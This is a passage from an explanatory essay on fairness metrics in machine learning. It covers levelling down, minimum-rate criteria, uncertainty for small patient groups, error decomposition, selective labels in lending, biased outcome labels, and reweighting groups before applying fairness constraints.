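Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute these failures to measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian values only equality, for its own sake, and would see some good in abolishing public housing if that ended unequal access to it. Few philosophers hold this view. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, and other theories give priority to the worst off or require only that everyone has enough.

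They propose using gaps as a warning and setting a minimum rate for every group instead. In the cancer example, a hospital that required a true positive rate of at least 80% would choose the second row of the table, which helps group B without making group A worse off.

Defenders of equal error rates have several replies. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a paper in which Matthias Kuppler and colleagues hold that nobody could adequately justify distributing prediction errors unequally. Equality may also reduce stigma and conflict between groups, benefits that error counts leave out, although Mittelstadt and colleagues think that levelling down creates its own stigma. Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds gives lenders an incentive to collect better data.

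The incentive argument seems weaker in a hospital. A lender loses its own money when equalized odds makes its decisions worse, whereas levelling down in cancer screening harms patients, who can't improve the data. A minimum rate gives the developer a similar incentive without harming patients in the better-served group, provided the hospital refuses to use any model that falls below the minimum. But a minimum still allows a gap above that level, and someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

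More recent clinical work has not settled this. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, let developers choose between shrinking the gap between groups and doing the best they can for the worst-served group. They say that if a hospital will see very few patients from a poorly served group, correcting the model may do more harm than good overall, and the hospital should document the problem and restrict the model's use. That advice avoids large losses for the majority, but it also makes the smallest groups the least likely to get a correction. Their table of definitions wrongly equates equalized odds with equal AUROC. In the Boston X-ray data, Black and white patients had similar AUROCs but different error rates.

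In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 papers and found 63 fairness measures, only 19 of them designed for health care. They report that researchers still disagree about whether to require equal performance across groups or a minimum for each. They also found that researchers pay too little attention to statistical uncertainty, which matters most for small groups.

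### Eleven patients

Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, show what happens when a group is extremely small. Their models predict whether a patient could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics on each day in intensive care. A false positive means recommending a switch on a day when the doctors kept the patient on intravenous antibiotics. The researchers counted a group as satisfying equalized odds if its true positive rate was at most 10 percentage points below the overall rate and its false positive rate at most 10 percentage points above it.

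They tested one model with five features and another with 37, each on ten random splits of the data. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the splits:

| Model and patients | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five features, all patients | 80% (5) | 25% (2) |
| Five features, Native American patients | 97% (7) | 43% (35) |
| 37 features, all patients | 85% (4) | 25% (4) |
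| 37 features, Native American patients | 100% (0) | 35% (23) |

The smaller model failed the test for Native American patients because of its false positive rate in that group. Bolton and colleagues then applied Fairlearn's post-processing with three constraints: equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, and both. At least one constraint fixed each of the other failures, but none fixed this one. The larger model passed without correction, exactly at the 10-point limit.

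Neither verdict means much, because the test sets included so few Native American patients. Bolton and colleagues report an average of only 11, and even that looks too high. The group made up 0.27% of the 4,347 hospital stays reserved for evaluation, or about 12 stays, and these were then divided among training, validation and testing. The 11 may therefore be days of treatment from just a few patients. The spread of the results also suggests this, since a false positive rate of 43% would have a standard deviation of about 35 points if each test set had only two independent truly negative cases.

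If the ten splits were independent, their average would have a margin of error of about 22 points, already more than the 18-point difference from the overall rate. The real margin is wider because the splits draw on the same dozen stays. An auditor who followed the minimum group sizes discussed earlier would call this group unresolved. Post-processing was no more likely to succeed, because it had to choose a cutoff from similarly few records.

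Corrections for one small group can also harm another. When Bolton and colleagues equalized true positive rates to help patients of about 90, the false positive rate for patients of about 20 rose from 29% to 61%. (The published rates for the older patients, 79% and 23%, already meet the stated limits, so some of the rows for age may be in the wrong order.)

### Too few records, or something else?

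Having few test records makes a group's error rate uncertain, while having few training records can make the error rate itself higher. A developer who sees a high error rate in a large enough test set still needs to know whether more training data would lower it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features.
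- Bias is the error that comes from a model that can't represent the best rule, however much data it gets.
- Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of a particular training sample.

In the earlier example of 20 types of applicant, even the best rule had a 40% error rate, all of it from noise. A model trained only on the small group's records added 6.3 points of error from variance with 100 records and 3.1 points with 500. Using the large group's model for the small group added 10 points of error from bias when half of the types had the opposite pattern.

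For yes-or-no decisions, variation between training samples increases error where the typical model is right but reduces error where the typical model is wrong. The exact formula therefore subtracts the variation in the second case instead of adding it everywhere.

More records reduce only variance. Reducing bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes new information about each patient. Chen, Johansson and Sontag also prove that if noise differs between two groups, their error rates can't be equal unless the developer finds new information or adds bias or variance to the best rule. Adding either to the better-predicted group is levelling down. Chen and colleagues consider randomly reversing decisions unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

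To estimate variance, a developer can train the model many times on random resamples of the data and see how often the predictions for a group's members change. Noise and bias are much harder to separate when patients have many features. A learning curve avoids that problem by treating them together. The developer trains on increasing amounts of data, measures the group's error each time, and fits the curve

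error in group a = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training records from the group and α, β and δ are different for each group. The first term is what more records can remove, and δ is the floor set by noise and bias.

Suppose a small group's error is 30% with 250 records, 27.1% with 500 and 25% with 1,000. A curve with β = 0.5 and a floor of 20% fits these figures. If a larger group's error has levelled off at 16%, the gap at 1,000 records is 9 points. More records from the small group could remove up to 5 of those points, but the other 4 would remain. Getting within 1 point of the floor would take about 25,000 records.

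Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that such curves also fit false positive and false negative rates well, so a developer can draw one for each cell. They warn that the floor is hard to estimate at practical sample sizes, because the first term still dominates. A group with a dozen hospital stays has too little data to fit a curve.

Differences in group size do not always explain differences in accuracy. In the Stanford readmission data, Black patients were the smallest racial group and had the lowest AUROC, but white patients, with 107,359 records, had the second lowest at 0.71, and "Other", with 20,270, had the highest. In the Boston X-rays, patients over 80 and patients under 40 each supplied roughly 50,000 images, yet the networks did much worse for the older patients. More images would probably not close that gap. Older patients often have several illnesses at once, and a radiologist who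 checked 1,200 reports found that the labels were least reliable for them.

### Where to collect new records

When variance is the problem, the developer has to decide which group to sample. Fallah and colleagues study this choice for two groups that must share one linear model, as US lending law is commonly understood to require. They measure each group's average squared error, not demographic parity or equalized odds.

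In their analysis, the decision-maker chooses a weight for each group's error and wants the model that minimises the weighted total. Training on a limited sample produces a slightly different model, whose weighted total can only be worse. Even when the total hardly changes, one group's error may rise while the other's falls. A developer who meant to weight both groups equally can therefore end up with a model that favours one of them because of sampling error.

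How to divide new records between the groups depends on what the developer already knows. If the developer knows how the features vary within each group, perhaps from a large set of records without outcomes, the best plan resembles Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling. In its basic form, the number of records from each group is proportional to

the group's weight × the standard deviation of its outcomes.

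Suppose a hospital can afford 1,200 new records and outcomes in group B vary twice as much as in group A. With equal weights, it should collect 400 records from group A and 800 from group B. If the weights follow population shares of 90% and 10%, it should collect about 980 and 220. In this example, the weights affect the split more than the difference in variation does. Fallah and colleagues' version also accounts for how the features vary in each group.

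If the developer must learn about the features from the same sample, a second source of error appears. It grows with the difference in how the features predict the outcome in the two groups. The same rule works when this difference is small, but when it is very large, the developer should collect more equal numbers from the two groups, even if one has a much larger weight. Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression, which is closer to the models that hospitals use to predict yes-or-no outcomes.

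Equalized odds would also require dividing each group by outcome, which this rule doesn't do. If 10% of group B has the outcome, 800 new records chosen at random from that group would add only about 80 patients to its smallest subgroup, those who had the outcome. A hospital that already knows how past patients fared could select more of those who had the outcome. It would then need to reweight the records in training, or the model would overestimate everyone's risk.

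## Outcomes that are biased or never observed

A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, whereas a hospital can usually look up what happened to its past patients. Missing outcomes matter for equalized odds, which compares people who share a true outcome, but not for demographic parity, which compares only decisions.

### A lender who sees only its own loans

Suppose 500 people from one group apply for loans and the lender approves 150:

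| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Rejected | 180 | 170 | 350 |
| All applicants | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The lender can calculate the selection rate, 30%, with a 95% margin of error of 4 percentage points. It can't calculate the true positive rate (120 of 300, or 40%) or the false positive rate (30 of 200, or 15%), because it doesn't know how many of the 350 rejected applicants would have repaid. If it counts only approved applicants, the true positive rate is 120 of 120, or 100%, and it is 100% in every other group too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the gap in true positive rates measured this way is always zero, however unequal the real rates are.

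The approved records are more useful for testing a new model, but they include only 30 known defaulters from the group. With so few, a false positive rate near one half has a margin of error of 18 percentage points. The margin would be 7 points if the lender could identify all 200 defaulters.

The approved applicants are also not a random sample, since the lender picked the people who looked safest. In the example, 80% of them repay, compared with 51% of those it rejected. Even among repayers, those the lender approved look safer on paper, so a new model will accept a larger share of them. Suppose it accepts 90% of the repayers the lender had approved and 30% of those it had rejected. In this group, the lender had approved 120 of the 300 repayers, so the new model's true positive rate is 54% (162 of 300). In a second group, the lender had approved 200 of 300 repayers, so the rate is 70% (210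 of 300). The approved records show no gap, because the rate among them is 90% in both groups, but among all applicants the first group, which the lender had treated more harshly, is still worse off by 16 points.

Kallus and Zhou (2018) call this residual unfairness in their paper *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. They simulated 100,000 loan applicants and chose each group's cutoff to equalize true positive rates among the approved. Whatever the advantaged group's cutoff, the matching cutoff for the disadvantaged group was higher than it would have been if they had used everyone's outcomes.

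*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) contains unusually good evidence of how much approved borrowers differ from applicants in general. Monedo, a small-loan company in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 approved in the usual way. Random approval is the most direct solution, but it is expensive, since about 530 more of the random loans went bad than would have at the usual rate. It also produces few records for small groups. If a group made up 10% of the random sample and repaid at the same rate as everyone else, the sample would have included only about 67 members of that group who repaid.

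When defaults are rare, a lender observes very few defaulters in a small group. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. Only 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. About 1,610 applications came from disadvantaged regions, enough to measure a selection rate to within 2 or 3 points, and about 656 of these were funded. If 2.0% of those loans also defaulted, the bank would know of only 13 defaulters in these regions. A false positive rate near one half, measured on those 13, would have a margin of error of 27 points.

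A lender can also predict the missing outcomes, but mistakes in the predictions then distort the gap. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, if the lender fills in the outcomes of rejected applicants,

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − rejection rate × prediction error / measured base rate).

The prediction error is the amount by which the model overestimates repayment among rejected applicants. If it overestimates by 10 percentage points in the group of 500, it counts 35 too many repayers, and the measured true positive rate falls from 40% to 36%. Adding more applicants won't correct this error, and it affects groups with higher rejection rates more. Kozodoi and colleagues used predicted outcomes to estimate how well a model would rank all of Monedo's applicants. The typical error in the estimated area under the ROC curve fell from 0.12 to 0.01. They didn't test error rates by group, where the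 predictions would be based on far fewer people.

### Checking parity without outcomes

Demographic parity avoids these problems, provided the lender keeps the records of the people it rejected. The lender can run a new model on all 500 applicants and count the acceptances the same day, without waiting to see who repays.

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, chose parity mainly for this reason. They asked language models to predict outcomes such as income from a written description of each person, and tried to make the predictions fairer by changing the instructions or examples in the prompt. Those models are now out of date, but the problem of missing outcomes is the same for newer ones. The researchers wanted methods that work with almost no labelled data, so they used only 50 labelled records to choose among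 prompts. On the Adult income data, a random 50 would include about two high-earning women, too few to compare true positive rates. They used the 50 records only to check accuracy, and measured parity on the 1,000-person test set, which would include about 330 women.

One of their methods tried 100 rounds of instructions, and they chose the best prompts partly by measuring parity on the same people they used for the final results. With about 330 women and 670 men, chance alone typically moves the parity gap by about 3 points, so the best of many prompts will look somewhat fairer than it is. A second unlabelled sample would easily fix this, but measuring equalized odds on new people would also require their outcomes.

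### Missing and mislabelled positives

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines whether a fairness criterion can make a classifier more accurate when the records understate how many people in a disadvantaged group are qualified.

Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200, and half of each group is qualified. The best possible classifier accepts half of each group. In each group, 80% of the people it accepts are qualified and 80% of those it rejects are unqualified, so its accuracy is 80%. The records for group A are correct, but those for group B can go wrong in two ways.

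In the first, qualified people are missing from the records at random, with, say, only one in five remaining. Among the people in group B whom the best classifier would accept, the records then contain 16 qualified and 20 unqualified. Among those it would reject, they contain 4 qualified and 80 unqualified. Ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects everyone in group B, because this makes 20 errors on the records and the best classifier makes 24. On real people, rejecting everyone misclassifies half of the group.

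Equal opportunity prevents this. Because the missing people are a random selection of the qualified ones, the best classifier still has a measured true positive rate of 80% in group B (16 of 20), the same as in group A. Under this criterion, a classifier that rejected everyone in group B would have to reject everyone in group A too, which would add 240 errors there. The best classifier makes the fewest errors of any that satisfy the criterion, so training finds it.

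In the second, nobody is missing, but a biased evaluator marks half of group B's qualified people as unqualified. The table compares accuracy on the biased records with accuracy on real people:

| Criterion in training | Positives missing: on records | Positives missing: real | Positives mislabelled: on records | Positives mislabelled: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 74% | 79% | 74% |
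| Equal opportunity | 80.0% | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | 80.0% | 80% | 69% | 72% |
| Demographic parity | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77% | 80% |

Measured against the true outcomes, the criteria improve accuracy in all but one case, although they appear to lower it in every case when measured against the recorded outcomes. With mislabelled positives, parity raises accuracy by 6 points but appears to lower it by 2. Equalized odds lowers it by 2 points but appears to lower it by 10. Parity is therefore 8 points more accurate than equalized odds by either measure. When positives are missing, parity is less accurate than equalized odds, by 1.7 points on the true outcomes and 2.4 on the recorded ones. A test set with the same bias as the training data can't show these differences between true and recorded accuracy. Accuracy losses on COMPAS may have a similar problem, because its outcomes are arrests,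 and Blum and Stangl cite evidence that arrest rates for some offences differ between groups that commit them about equally often.

Equalized odds fails when the evaluator has marked qualified people as unqualified, because accepting them is counted as a false positive. Even the best classifier then has a measured false positive rate of 40% in group B and 20% in group A. Training to equalize these rates makes decisions in group A worse, although the difference comes from the evaluator's mistakes rather than from the people being judged.

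Blum and Stangl conclude that parity is inadequate under both kinds of bias, but their counterexample covers only missing positives. In it, the best classifier accepts 50% of group A's records and 30% of group B's (36 of 120), so parity rules it out. A classifier trained under parity has to accept more of group B, and it ends up accepting 64% of the real group. With mislabelled positives, the best classifier accepts half of each group, which satisfies parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives exact conditions for parity to find the best classifier. If the only bias is mislabelling, these simplify to the same condition as for equal opportunity.

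Demographic parity can still work when positives are missing if the developer measures selection rates on everyone who applied instead of on the labelled records. In the example, training then finds the best classifier. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions also hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample. A difference in whose selection rates are counted would probably explain why the two results disagree.

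### What the result depends on

Let r be group B's share of the population, η the best classifier's error rate, β the share of group B's positives who stay in the records, and ν the share of those whom the evaluator mislabels. If no negatives are missing, equal opportunity finds the best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η) × β × (1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

This means that rejecting everyone in both groups must produce more errors on the records than the best classifier. The left-hand side is 0.47 in the first version of the example and 0.44 in the second. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the condition holds however severe the bias is. The condition is easier to meet when the disadvantaged group is small, because group A's correct records then dominate the training data.

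The other assumptions are more demanding. The best classifier must accept the same share of both groups and be equally accurate for everyone, so there are no borderline cases. The bias must affect qualified people at random, whatever their features. Sharma and Deshpande relax the equal-accuracy assumption by letting accuracy vary from person to person. For arbitrary data, they need either a classifier that can decline to decide uncertain cases or one that stays the same when the data change slightly.

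Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tests their result on limited samples, using equalized odds and simulated data with missing positives. The minority is a fifth of the population, and even the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time. With 300 training records, the fair model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of new people, averaged over different amounts of bias. Agreement rose to 94.2% with 3,000 records and 98.2% with 30,000.

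With 300 records and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, agreement within the minority was only about 64%. There would have been about 30 minority positives before the deletion and three afterwards. When the bias was mild, the criterion could make the classifier worse. With 3,000 records and at most 20% of those positives deleted, ordinary training came closer to the best classifier than training with the criterion did.

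Unequal base rates caused failures that more data didn't prevent. When the best classifier accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the fair model agreed with it on only 42% of the minority, even with 30,000 training records. When base rates differ, the best classifier has unequal true positive rates even on correct data, so equalized odds rules it out.

### Correcting group proportions first

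Sometimes every recorded outcome is right but the groups appear in the wrong proportions. A minority might make up 10% of the records at the hospitals that trained a model and 30% of the patients where doctors will use it. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that researchers should correct the proportions before they measure how much a criterion reduces accuracy. Otherwise they compare the fair model with one trained for the wrong population.

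Their protocol reweights the training records so that the smaller group's share of the total weight is

(1 − γ) × its share of the target population + γ × its share of the records.

Setting γ to 0 corrects the proportions fully, but a few people may then influence the model too much. If 50 of 1,000 records are women and the target population is half women, each woman counts ten times as much as in ordinary training, and at the rate in the Adult dataset, only five or six of them would be high earners. The developer therefore chooses γ by testing on held-out records. The resulting model has no fairness criterion and is the baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by adding one.

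Asiaee and Aryan tried this on Adult with those proportions. Parity appeared to raise accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%, a gain of 1.4 points, but that was 1.3 points below the corrected baseline of 77.5%. In a milder test, where women made up 10% of the training records, correction raised the baseline only from 82.8% to 83.1%. Adding parity to the corrected model lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, to 78.5%.

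The direction of the argument is convincing, but the numbers are less so. The loss of 1.3 points is the difference between a corrected model without parity and an uncorrected one with it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of parity. In another of their experiments, with the same number of records and only 1% women, the uncorrected model has 82.3% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with 74.8% under a milder imbalance.

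Reaching parity also doesn't require losing 4.6 points of accuracy, as they assume it does. The corrected model's parity gap was 8.2 points, and women were half of the test population. Accepting another 8.2% of women would close the gap by changing 4.1% of all decisions, so accuracy would fall by at most 4.1 points. The rest of the loss must come from their training method.

They tested only parity, but group proportions also affect the measured accuracy loss from equalized odds. For a fixed classifier, the parity and odds gaps don't depend on group size, but overall accuracy does, because it is an average weighted by group size. Suppose the employer's group B, with its base rate of 20%, is really 40% of applicants, not 20%. With perfect prediction, parity then lowers accuracy by 12 points instead of 6, because the errors it adds fall on group B. If the data are useless for group B, equalized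 odds lowers accuracy by 21 points instead of 28, because the errors it adds fall on group A.
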